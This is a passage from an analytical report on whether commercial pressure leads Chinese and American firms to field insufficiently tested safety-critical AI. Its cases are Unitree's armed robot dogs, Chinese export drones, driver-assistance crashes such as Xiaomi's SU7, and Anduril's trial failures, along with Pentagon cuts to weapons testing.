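Unitree says it does not sell to China's military, and it is not known how the PLA got the dog in the 2024 video, according to a Financial Times report in the NZ Herald. The company's marketing manager said it had learned of the footage from the internet. Unitree signed a pledge in 2022 not to weaponise its robots. But it did not answer Kharon's questions about the PLA's use of its products. Austin Wang of RAND, an American research organisation, told Kharon that Unitree might break the law by disclosing what it knew, because Beijing tightened its rules on publishing military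 information in March 2025.

Universities are one possible route to the PLA. Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence work. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022 that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". A careful seller would have questioned that order if it had seen the documents. There is no public evidence that these robots reached a military unit.

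### From drills to regular service

American lawmakers described the 2024 exercise in stronger terms when they asked the Pentagon to list Unitree as a Chinese military company, writing that the PLA had "publicly fielded" the armed dog (Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues, 2025). The Pentagon added Unitree to the list in June 2026. "Fielded" normally implies regular service, though, and the public evidence shows only trials. The latest example is an armed version of Unitree's wheeled robot dog, the AS2-W, which reportedly appeared in joint drills in Mongolia shortly before *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the civilian model.

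| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Rifle-armed dogs in an exercise with five South-East Asian countries | Trial |
| May 2024 | Rifle-armed Unitree dog in an exercise with Cambodia | Trial |
| November 2024 | PLA tender for dogs that scout in groups and clear explosives | Request |
| April 2025 | PLA video of a Unitree Go2 shooting at a target | Trial at most |
| July 2025 | Rifle and rocket demonstration at a Chongqing college | Trial at most |
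| Mid-2026 | Armed AS2-W reported in joint drills in Mongolia | Trial |

The robot dogs' appearance at a joint exercise is weak evidence that the technology is mature. CNN quotes an unnamed expert in the state-run Global Times who reasoned that the dogs must have reached "a certain level of technical maturity", because armies don't usually take new equipment to joint exercises. But an exercise with a friendly country is also a chance to show off, and the dogs faced no radio jamming or enemy fire. Analysts told Kharon in 2025 that such dogs probably had limited battlefield use for the time being.

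The November 2024 tender was more ambitious than anything in the drills. Dogs that scout together have to share what they find and divide up the ground, so one dog's mistake could mislead the whole group. The Reuters review that described the tender, as published in BusinessWorld, does not link it to Unitree or any other supplier.

### Speed and security at Unitree

Unitree competes on speed. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, said in 2021 that the company had released at least one or two products every year, while its American rival Boston Dynamics had taken five years to put its robot dog on sale. But faster development doesn't necessarily mean less testing. According to The Standard's *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (2026), Unitree also drew on openly published research that the US military had funded, which would have saved it some work.

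The pressure for speed comes mainly from civilian customers. Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and its Go2 model costs about $1,600. A PLA order for 100 Go2s would be worth about $160,000 and raise unit sales by about half a per cent. The company would have little reason to rush a product for a customer that small, though it might hope for larger orders later.

Unitree's civilian products have had serious security flaws. In 2025 independent researchers disclosed a weakness in the wireless set-up of several Unitree models that could let a nearby attacker take over a robot. The attack could then spread to other robots. The researchers said they had warned the company months earlier and that it had stopped replying. After the disclosure, Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates.

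This fits the theory that a firm will test too little when its customers can't judge the result. Few people who buy a cheap robot dog can check its wireless security. The flaw would be much more dangerous if the robot carried a rifle, and more dangerous still in a group of the kind the PLA requested. But the military could remove or replace the wireless equipment, and it is unclear whether the dogs in the drills had the flaw.

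Civilian sales also helped expose the problem. Anyone can buy a Unitree robot and take it apart, so the PLA received a free warning about a product it was trying out. Independent researchers can't easily do the same with a military drone.

### The record of China's exported drones

The CH-4, made by the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, is an armed drone about the size of the American Predator. People on the ground fly it remotely, so its record is evidence about how well a state firm builds and supports its products, not about AI.

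Iraq began using its CH-4s in combat in October 2015. By mid-2018 its air force claimed that they had carried out more than 260 strikes, according to RUSI, a London defence think tank. In 2019 the Lead Inspector General's *Lead IG Report to the U.S. Congress*, an official review of the American-led campaign against Islamic State, found that maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s fully mission capable. The War Zone's *Only One Of Iraq’s Chinese CH-4B Drones Is Mission Capable* notes that some of the others may still have been able to fly certain missions.

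The American-led coalition later reported that contract problems had grounded the whole fleet. But according to Binnie's *Iraq returns CH-4 UAV to service*, Iraq's defence minister said in August 2022 that Iraq had put the drones into storage in 2017 because of their age. That is hard to reconcile with the later reports of strikes, and in 2017 the drones had been in Iraqi service for only about two years.

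Iraq's CH-4 drones, which had been almost useless in 2019, began to return to service in August 2022 under a support contract that Iraq signed with the manufacturer in 2021. They flew 37 hours in January 2023 and 86 in February, according to figures in Binnie's *Iraq increasing airborne ISR capacity*. This was 55 per cent of the hours that Iraq's fixed-wing surveillance aircraft flew in those two months.

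Some of them still crashed. Photographs from August 2022 seemed to show the wreckage of one near its base, weeks after the first had returned to service. China Defense Blog's *Non Headline News Of The Day* (2025), a less authoritative source, reports that another went down in April 2025 for unknown reasons.

Jordan acquired six CH-4Bs in about 2016 and put them all up for sale in June 2019. According to RUSI, the assistant commander of Jordan's air force had said in November 2018 that the force was unhappy with them, but he did not explain why. An air force colonel later said in UAS Vision's *Jordan Sells Off Chinese UAVs* that the sale was meant to give Jordan a smaller air force with aircraft that were easier to maintain. The 29 aircraft on offer also included American and European models. The National Interest's *One Nation Is Selling Off Its Chinese Combat Drones* (2019) suggests that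 Jordan may have hoped to replace the CH-4Bs with American drones. It is unclear whether anyone bought the CH-4Bs.

Algeria reportedly decided against buying the CH-4 drone after two crashed during tests in 2013 and 2014. Whatever caused the crashes, the tests seem to have protected Algeria from a bad purchase.

The reliability of the Wing Loong, a family of armed drones from the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC, is harder to judge. The War Zone says several versions have sold well abroad, but sales figures don't measure how often the drones break down. Identifying the drones can also be difficult. Libya's government complained to the United Nations that its opponents had obtained Wing Loongs from Jordan, yet Janes notes that Jordan is not known to have owned any. If observers mistake one type of drone for another, they may also attribute crashes to the wrong type.

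### Were the makers at fault?

Iraq also had more than ten ScanEagles, small surveillance drones from a subsidiary of Boeing, but they flew only two missions between March and the end of June 2019. The Lead Inspector General attributed this to Iraqi training in the United States, a lapse in maintenance contracts and signal interference. Iraq's drones from a private American company and its drones from a Chinese state company were both flying little, so its difficulties with maintenance are a more likely explanation than who owned the manufacturer.

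Other armed forces have had doubts about keeping ScanEagles in service. According to Stars and Stripes, the Pentagon spent at least $174 million on them for Afghanistan between 2015 and 2019, and a government watchdog found that it could not judge whether Afghan forces could sustain the programme.

Experienced operators also lose drones. The US Air Force lost two Predators within three days in October 2015 during the campaign against Islamic State, one of them after a mechanical failure, according to *Two Predators Supporting OIR Crash* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine also reported that a technical failure brought down another over Iraq the following January. These losses do not show that Predators were less reliable than CH-4s, because reliability depends on crashes per flight hour and the Americans flew far more.

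Poor operation could also have caused some of the Chinese drones' problems. Chinese operators seem to have taken part in Iraq's early missions, though RUSI could not establish whose procedures they followed. If they also helped to keep the drones flying and later went home, their departure might partly explain the decline by 2019. But the manufacturer shares responsibility for maintenance, since drones become less reliable when it is slow to send spare parts. The "contractual problems" in Iraq could have meant that the manufacturer was slow to send parts or that Iraq didn't pay for them.

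Much of the evidence also comes from American officials, who had an interest in publicising faults in Chinese drones. In late 2022 an American office in Baghdad was working with Iraq's defence ministry to convert its army aviation fleet entirely to American-made aircraft, according to Scramble's *Iraqi AAC fleet modernisation*. But in this case the officials were just as frank about the American ScanEagles, which makes their figures more credible.

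### Does ownership explain the difference?

The CH-4's maker may have had little to fear from dissatisfied customers, because American export rules prevented many countries from buying Predators, and Chinese drones and their missiles were cheap. Iraq later ordered the larger CH-5 (Binnie, 2024). Iraqis had completed a CH-5 training course by September 2023, according to *China allegedly snags first international customer for CH-5 UAV* (Asian Military Review). *Iraq tests Chinese strike drone at Ain Al-Asad after Coalition exit* (Shafaq News, 2026) reports that the Iraqi army fired missiles from a CH-5 in a February 2026 test, which Iraq's defence ministry said achieved "high precision".

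So China kept Iraq as a customer even though Iraq's first fleet was grounded. That fits the argument that repeat business encourages reliability only if the buyer can buy elsewhere. But Iraq may have ordered the CH-5 because it was satisfied with the repaired CH-4s, or because it valued low prices more than availability.

Most of this record concerns reliability rather than safety. A drone that can't take off is useless to its owner, but it can't hit the wrong target. Crashes are a greater danger to people on the ground, and public reports seldom establish what caused them.

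The two companies are also less different than the labels "private" and "state" suggest. Unitree received emergency state funding in 2017, and the investment arm of state-owned China Mobile joined its funding round in June 2025. It may no longer count as a private firm under the definition used for the PLA's contracts. The CH-4's maker is state-owned but sells its drones abroad, so it has commercial incentives too.

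The drones' record gives good reason to doubt that state ownership guarantees reliable equipment, but it doesn't show that private firms do any better. Unitree's dogs have no public record of failures in military use, but they are only known to have been used in short drills that state media chose to show. Small ground robots and large aircraft also break down in different ways, and the PLA may get better support from a Chinese state company than foreign customers do.

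A fairer test would compare drones of similar size in the same air force. The PLA already flies the TB-001 from the private company Sichuan Tengden as well as drones from state firms, so it could compare their crashes per flying hour. A clear answer would require a lot of flying. If private drones averaged one crash every 10,000 hours and state-built drones averaged two, there would still be about a 39 per cent chance that the state-built drones would crash no more often than the private ones over 10,000 hours each. At the rate Iraq flew its CH-4s in early 2023, it would take more than 13 years to fly that many hours.

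## Driver assistance in Chinese cars

Chinese carmakers are selling driver-assistance AI in a price war, and its failures happen on public roads, where they can kill people. Driver assistance therefore provides some of the best public evidence of how Chinese firms handle safety-critical AI under commercial pressure, even though the customers are civilians.

Engineers grade automated driving from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in when necessary. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions and alerts a person to take over when it can't continue. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a set area. In early 2025, all the systems on sale to Chinese drivers were at Level 2 or below.

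### How driver assistance reached cheap cars

On 10 February 2025 BYD, the leading Chinese carmaker, announced that more than 20 of its models would include its "God's Eye" driver assistance at no extra cost. Lionel Lim's *BYD expands 'God's Eye' intelligent driving into its entry level cars* (2025) reports that BYD had previously offered such features only in cars priced above $30,000. BYD now included them in the Seagull, which cost 69,800 yuan (about $9,600). Tesla charged about $9,000 for its system alone, according to Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025).

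The next day, shares in three of BYD's rivals fell 6 to 10 per cent. Leapmotor, Toyota and others soon put similar features in affordable cars. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reported that the industry expected to sell nearly 10 million cars with motorway navigation in 2025, almost half of all new passenger cars in China.

Carmakers have less incentive to make driver assistance reliable when they include it at no extra charge. Buyers can see from a brochure whether a car has motorway assistance, but not how often it fails to detect a stationary lorry. The maker also earns nothing directly from a better version, though a bad one can lose it sales of the whole car.

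Advertising made it even harder for buyers to judge these systems. *智驾警钟再被敲响* (2025), a Chinese newspaper article, lists slogans promising that drivers could hold meetings at the wheel or answer emails on the way to work. Another slogan was that 99 per cent of situations needed no intervention. Even if that were true, a driver who met 50 situations a day would have to intervene every other day on average.

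### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on a motorway in Anhui province and caught fire. The driver and her two passengers died. Xiaomi, better known for smartphones, had been selling cars for only a year. It published this sequence from the car's data:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Less than 20 minutes before the crash | The driver has the assistance system switched on, and the car later warns her that her hands are off the wheel |
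| 10:44:24 pm | The car, travelling at 116 km/h, warns of an obstacle and starts to brake |
| About one second later | The driver takes over, steers 22 degrees to the left and applies the brakes at 31 per cent |
| One or two seconds after that | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

Accounts differ over whether the driver had two or three seconds between the warning and the impact, but either way she reacted quickly. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) cites an American figure of 2.3 seconds for the average response to an urgent alert.

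The disputed second matters a great deal because hard braking on a dry road cuts a car's speed by nearly 30 km/h every second. Even with perfect braking, the car would have hit at almost 90 km/h with one second left, and at just under 60 km/h with two. The SU7 had earned the top rating in a similar crash test at 64 km/h.

An industry source told KrASIA that camera-based systems of this type detect objects much less reliably beyond 60 metres. At 116 km/h, a car covers that distance in less than two seconds. If the source is right, the system could drive at speeds that left a human too little time to take over after it reliably detected an obstacle. Allowing those speeds was a design decision, and engineers could have found the problem through simple arithmetic before any road test.

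The car's separate emergency braking system didn't prevent the crash either. Xiaomi said the system did not respond to obstacles such as cones and barriers, which might have set off the brakes by mistake. The standard SU7 also lacked lidar, a laser sensor that detects objects at long range in the dark. Leaving it out saved money, but engineers disagree about whether driver-assistance systems need lidar, and Tesla also relies mainly on cameras.

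Although the owner's manual warned that the collision system might miss construction materials, the driver had told her mother that the technology was proven. Many other drivers probably also know little about its limits. *Fatal car crash in Anhui raises public concern* (Zhao, 2025) cites a survey in which only 25 per cent of consumers said they had received adequate training in smart driving.

No official finding on the cause appears to be public, so most of these details come from Xiaomi, whose product was involved. The company gave the data to the police, and its founder promised not to evade responsibility. One crash also can't show whether the system was more dangerous than an unassisted driver, because that requires comparing crashes per kilometre.

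Investors and car buyers reacted against Xiaomi after the crash, at least briefly. Its shares fell by as much as 6.1 per cent on 1 April, although *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash* (Lew, 2025) notes that a recent share sale had also weighed on the price. Fortune's *Xiaomi EV sales fall after deadly crash, false advertising claims* (2025) reports that car sales declined from mid-April. The lasting effect is hard to judge from deliveries, because customers had been waiting up to a year for their cars.

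### What the regulators did

China's industry ministry and its market regulator began tightening the rules a month before the crash. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* describes their joint notice of 25 February 2025 on approvals, recalls and software updates. According to Just Auto, the notice required better reporting of accidents and brought some updates that fix safety defects under the recall rules, so carmakers could no longer treat every such fix as an ordinary upgrade.

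On 16 April, 18 days after the crash, the ministry called in nearly 60 industry representatives. Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025) relies on a transcript of the meeting, which one participant confirmed. Officials banned the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" from advertisements for driver assistance. They also told firms to stop using remote updates to test and improve these systems on customers' cars without approval.

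The ministry's own public statement was less specific. It told carmakers to test rigorously, define the limits of their systems and avoid exaggeration, according to *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features* (Xiao, 2025). The police added that false advertising could bring a fine of five to ten times the cost of the advertisement, according to Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash*.

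In August the market regulator, SAMR (2025), published a draft that would forbid carmakers from sending customers insufficiently tested software or using updates to hide defects. The following month Xiaomi recalled 116,887 standard SU7s. Yicai's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* reports that the regulator had found their motorway assistance could fail to recognise, warn of or handle certain extreme situations. Xiaomi provided a free remote update as the remedy. The recall covered cars built as late as 30 August, so Xiaomi kept making cars with the defect for five months after three people died.

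### A road test of 36 cars

In July 2025 the state broadcaster CCTV and Dongchedi, ByteDance's car-information service, closed a motorway to test driver assistance in 36 cars. They staged six dangerous motorway situations and nine urban ones, using dummies and mock vehicles. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports that the cars passed 44 of 183 motorway tests (24 per cent) and 103 of 233 urban tests (44 per cent). No car passed every test. In a night-time scenario with roadworks and a truck, 47 per cent of the cars avoided danger.

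The organisers chose hard cases, so these results don't show how often the cars would fail in ordinary driving. Each car also had only one attempt at each scenario, iChongqing reports, so a car that would avoid a given obstacle half the time could easily look much worse or better than it is. But luck probably doesn't explain all the differences between cars. If every car had had the same 24 per cent chance of passing each motorway test, about nine of the 36 would have failed all of them, but 15 did.

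Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each passed five of the six motorway scenarios, the best results in the test. Tesla seeks profit too, so the profit motive alone can't account for its rivals' poor results. Tesla may have more reason to make the feature work because it charges for it, but its long experience with these systems may also explain its better results.

American systems also have trouble with stationary objects. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, covers two fatal crashes in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed.

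Changan, a Chinese state-owned firm, has had a similar failure. In October 2025 one of its cars hit a lorry on a motorway in Jiangxi, killing three people. Internet Info Agency's *Changan Qiyuan A07 Crash Kills Three* (2026) reports that the driver took both hands off the wheel for 13 seconds, starting 26 seconds after switching on the assistance system. Official investigators blamed the distracted driver and the lorry, which had stopped illegally. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, the car had also failed to detect the lorry. Changan competes in the same price war as the private carmakers, so competition may matter more here than ownership, though two crashes are far too few to tell.

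### Mandatory standards and permits

By mid-2026, 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 assistance. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) describes the first compulsory national safety standard for these systems, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, 21 months after the Xiaomi crash. The standard covers the systems' functions, data recording, driver interaction and user training. A second standard follows in 2028, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Mandates Two L2 ADAS National Standards, Phased Implementation from 2027* (2026).

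A separate standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Manufacturers must test in simulation, on closed tracks and on roads. Assessors will then examine the company's capability, run confirmatory tests and review its safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe for its intended use. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported the publication of the final text on 1 September.

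Permits for these cars come through a pilot scheme that four ministries launched in November 2023. Lawyers at Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, say that a model must pass an approval process and can then drive only in designated areas, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The carmaker has to apply jointly with the organisation that will run the cars. The scheme separates trials from general sale much more clearly than remote updates to customers' cars did.

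The standards also shift some of the blame for crashes to carmakers, which have often argued that the driver should have been paying attention. City News Service says carmakers will bear some legal responsibility when a Level 3 or 4 system is driving, and recorded data should show who was in control. The driver remains responsible when using a Level 2 system.

Carmakers helped write these rules. Eighteen manufacturers, including BYD and Xiaomi, drafted the standard for higher automation. They know the technology well, but they also benefit from requirements that their current products can meet.

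### Does the PLA face the same problem?

Competition rewards early release in both markets. A carmaker without driver assistance loses customers, and a software firm that delivers late may lose a PLA contract. The cars show that Chinese firms, private and state-owned, will sell safety-critical AI with serious known limits when their competitors do the same. This makes the second link in the chain more plausible for military suppliers but doesn't establish it, because the PLA can check a product in ways that a family buying a car can't.

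The PLA can demand the source code, run its own trials under jamming and refuse to pay if the product fails. It can order every user to train, and it can give new software to one battalion before the rest of the army, whereas BYD put its system into more than 20 models at once. These powers make the military case less worrying than the civilian one, provided that the PLA uses them and its inspectors understand what they are testing.

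But if the PLA's tests miss a fault, fewer people can find it. Dongchedi could test 36 cars and publish the results, whereas nobody outside the armed forces can do that with a targeting program, and there are no bereaved families with lawyers and access to the press. The industry ministry may want the car industry to succeed, but it doesn't buy the cars. The PLA decides what it needs, judges whether the product is ready and investigates any accident, so the officers who approved a bad system may influence whether anyone hears of it.

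Civilian oversight in China is less open than this contrast suggests. Authorities have allegedly censored reports of some deadly crashes, according to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026). Critics also risk being sued. In February 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), Xiaomi announced that a court had ordered an online publisher to pay it 5 million yuan for spreading false and disparaging claims. The claims may well have been false, but an award that large could also discourage accurate criticism.

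Heavy use exposes faults in cars, even when companies and officials would prefer silence. Suppose a fault causes one fatal crash every 500 million kilometres. If the 116,887 recalled SU7s each drove 10,000 kilometres a year, the fault would cause two or three fatal crashes a year. A military fleet of 500 vehicles, each driving 5,000 kilometres a year, would average one such crash every 200 years. The small fleet does less harm in peacetime, but if the fault occurs much more often in combat, the PLA may first discover it there.

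The nearest military equivalent of Level 2 driving is decision support software, which also leaves a human formally in charge. The Xiaomi driver had a second or two to correct the system's mistake, and in the Changan case investigators blamed the driver for not watching. A commander who has to approve a target within seconds may have similarly little time to correct a mistake, and investigators could also blame him.

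## American defence start-ups and the Pentagon's push for speed

The United States openly encourages private start-ups to make weapons, and the Pentagon has told its staff to adopt AI faster. If commercial pressure leads to unsafe deployment, the evidence should be easier to find there than in China, because American soldiers, officials and companies reveal far more. Most of the start-ups' known failures happened in trials. A far worse error happened in combat in February 2026, when American missiles hit an Iranian school. Planners had used AI to help prepare targets, but nobody has shown that the software malfunctioned.

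Several of the start-ups' failures involve Anduril, a private American company that makes drones and military software.

| Date | Fault | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| From 2022 | Anduril's early Ghost drones struggle with Russian jamming in Ukraine | Use in combat |
| January 2025 | A Ghost X drone spins and crashes near soldiers in Germany | Trial, during an exercise |
| May 2025 | More than a dozen drone boats stop themselves | Trial |
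| Mid-2025 | A drone boat under tow accelerates and capsizes a support boat | Trial |
| July 2025 | A drone boat hits a stalled one off California | Trial |
| September 2025 | An Army memo lists security faults in a command network | Trial |
| November 2025 | Two of Anduril's Altius drones crash in Air Force tests | Trial |

### Drone boats in Navy trials

During the July 2025 test, one autonomous boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another boat hit it, jumped over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos and found that two rival start-ups, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. In the towing accident a few weeks earlier, the support boat's captain went into the water but declined medical attention after being rescued.

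A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' systems and outside autonomy software. L3Harris, a large established contractor, supplied software that controlled some of the vessels. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract with L3Harris worth almost $20 million, though the company stands behind its product. The Navy found the communication fault by running the boats' systems and the autonomy software together, and neither maker would necessarily have found it by testing its own product alone.

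The Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month while trials were still exposing faults. The Navy can fix bad software on boats it already owns, but a fault in the hull would be in all of them. It is unclear whether any unit had begun to rely on the boats.

In April 2025, three months before the collision, the Navy office that buys these boats praised a demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's vessels as a major step forward.

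The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), reports that the boats that stopped themselves in May were running Lattice, Anduril's control software, and had not carried out their commands. Anduril, apparently describing the same incident, says a software fault left several boats needing a tow and that it fixed the fault before testing resumed. Stopping is often the safest thing a malfunctioning boat can do in a trial, but in battle a stopped boat is an easy target. The July collision showed that it can also be a hazard to nearby boats.

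### Anduril's drones in trials and in Ukraine

The Altius is a winged drone that can carry out surveillance or deliver explosives. In one of the November 2025 tests, an Air Force plane released an Altius over Florida and it fell 8,000 feet to the ground. A second Altius spiralled down soon afterwards. Reuters said in *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* that it could not establish how many other flights had failed. Anduril said the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results. The drone's reliability can't be judged from the two crashes alone, because they would be a respectable record for a drone of this kind over 1,000 flights but a terrible one over ten.

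Anduril replied that it tests constantly and learns by failing. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes the company as saying "we do fail … a lot". The company says more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year. In one case, checks revealed a software fault that made the Altius launch tube recoil dangerously. The company paused the demonstration and flew the drone two days later.

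This is a good defence of trials. Engineers can fix a fault they find on a test range before soldiers encounter it in battle, and Ding recommends the same short cycles of testing and repair. But the argument works better for a prototype than for the Altius, which Anduril had already described as ready for battle. The company had sent about 100 to Ukraine in 2023 and begun deliveries to Taiwan. On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced that it would buy up to $50 million more. Officials had presumably settled that purchase before the crash, and the contract was partly for further testing.

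The only combat fault in the table occurred in Ukraine. Early in the war, Anduril sent about 40 Ghosts, reconnaissance drones that resemble miniature helicopters. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Ukrainian soldiers were frustrated. Anduril said everyone had trouble with jamming at first, and that intense electronic warfare left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent.

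Anduril kept engineers in Ukraine at its own expense and redesigned the drone. It delivered the new Ghost X in December 2023 and says this version also passed American jamming tests. The first Ghosts seem to have been sent to Ukraine before anyone had tested them adequately for conditions there. The direct harm was probably limited, because a reconnaissance drone does not strike targets, but when one was lost, troops who had relied on its images would have had to manage without them.

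The Ghost X that crashed in Germany had a rotor fault, which Anduril says it fixed. An Army spokesman praised the drone's performance but said it needed better power management in extreme cold. According to Anduril, one brigade flew it for more than 200 hours on nearly 400 flights and "performed 300 percent more effectively" than units without it. Chomsky's article does not explain how effectiveness was measured.

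Anduril also cites the view that "an 85 percent solution" available now is far better than a perfect one that arrives too late. Whether that is true depends on how the system fails. An army can make up for 15 failed surveillance flights in every 100 by sending more drones, but if software wrongly identifies 15 of every 100 targets, sending more drones increases the number of errors.

Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, told Semafor that the company was getting bad publicity because it was disrupting an industry and others were looking for ways to knock it down. Established contractors have a motive to pass on damaging stories, so the public may hear about more of the start-ups' faults than the older firms'. But Anduril itself confirmed several of the incidents.

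### The Army's warning about its command network

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control network, or NGC2, is meant to share live data among soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, a data-analysis company, and other partners including Microsoft. Anduril said the prototype was working in a field test eight weeks later. Soldiers used it to fire howitzers on a range in Colorado, and Anduril said they could fire in seconds while crews using the old system struggled with delays.

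On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official, wrote in an internal memo that Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication network should be treated as "very high risk". Any authorised user could reach all the data, whatever their security clearance, and the system kept no record of what they did. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that one application had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and that three others each had more than 200 weaknesses still to be assessed. Chiulli thought an enemy might gain lasting access without anyone noticing. An intruder might be able to do far more than read messages, because the network carries firing orders.

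The memo also criticised an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", according to ExecutiveGov. A buyer at a demonstration can see how quickly a howitzer fires but not whether the software logs its users, so a company in a hurry has reason to leave the logging until later. It is unclear whether the Army initially asked for these controls, so the choice may not have been Anduril's alone.

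Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports that the Army said it had since reduced the risks. The Army's chief information officer said that most problems took only days or weeks to fix and that one application still needed work, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*. Anduril called the memo outdated, and Palantir said nobody had found weaknesses in its own platform, but these assurances all come from the buyer and its suppliers.

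The third step in the chain, in which the military fails to catch a poor product, did not happen in this case. An Army official found the faults in a prototype, before regular service, and recorded them in writing.

Anduril kept the Army's business despite the faults. In March 2026 the Army gave the company an enterprise contract worth up to $20 billion over ten years, intended partly to speed up fielding (U.S. Army, 2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in June the Army chose Anduril's Lattice as the basis for handling data across NGC2, which the Army was preparing to extend to the whole force. If Anduril had fixed the faults, that was reasonable, since a company that loses its contract over every fault in a trial will learn to hide them. Penalties are more useful when a product fails after the supplier has declared it ready.

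### Cuts at the testing office

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that the military had tested badly. The office reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, so the services that buy a weapon aren't the only ones to judge whether it works. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered deep cuts to the office. He wrote in a memo quoted by Military Times (2025) that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons.

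The order limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The office previously had 82 civilians and 12 military staff, a defence official told DefenseScoop. The number of weapons programmes it oversaw also fell from 265 to 173, according to an August 2026 letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The average therefore rose from about 2.8 programmes per person to about 3.8. The workload per person probably rose by more than this, because the order also ended contractor support.

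In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), Congress's auditors at the GAO examined the effects of the job cuts. Staff told the auditors that they were handling more programmes than before, including some in areas they did not understand. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work under a support contract stopped. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. They may have exaggerated the damage because their colleagues had just lost their jobs, but the auditors agreed that the office could now oversee less.

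A particular concern is the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route that lets the services develop prototypes and field new systems quickly. In February 2026 the testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts under this route. Some of its staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid certain realistic trials. This matters for start-ups because their first military contracts are often for prototypes.

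The cuts can't explain the early Ghosts' trouble in Ukraine, which happened before them, and the Army's own technology staff found the faults in NGC2. If the cuts harm reliability, the evidence is more likely to come from weapons that reach troops in the next few years.

### What the new policies say about speed and risk

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy signed by Hegseth. In it, he describes military AI as a race and tells staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean how well a system pursues the goals its designers intended. If Hegseth meant it in that sense, he was telling the department to accept systems that sometimes pursue the wrong goal.

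As Horowitz argues, delay can lead to deaths when a new system is better than the one it replaces. But the strategy states its judgement as a general rule, and its projects range from office assistants to AI agents that help with every step from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning attacks on targets. Haste is harder to justify for an agent that could pick the wrong target than for an office assistant that could misfile a document.

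The strategy also orders staff to eliminate "blockers" to processes including "test and evaluation and certification". That could mean making tests quicker or doing fewer of them. In a speech that month, Hegseth included test and evaluation among the barriers the department was "blowing up", according to Air University. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not set by law. The directive on autonomous weapons is a policy, not a law, so the board might be able to waive parts of it. It is unclear whether the board has waived a test for any weapon.

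The strategy requires suppliers to be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying models. Like the buyer in the invented example, the Pentagon now favours the faster firm, so a company that wants longer to test a military version could lose business. Officials must measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but the strategy does not require them to measure how often the systems fail.

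Companies can also influence the buyer. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, saying that the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China, which he blames on excessive regulation and bureaucracy. Sankar may be sincere, but his company also gains if the Pentagon buys faster. The profit motive can therefore lead to less testing even when suppliers pass every required test, because they can persuade the buyer to require less.

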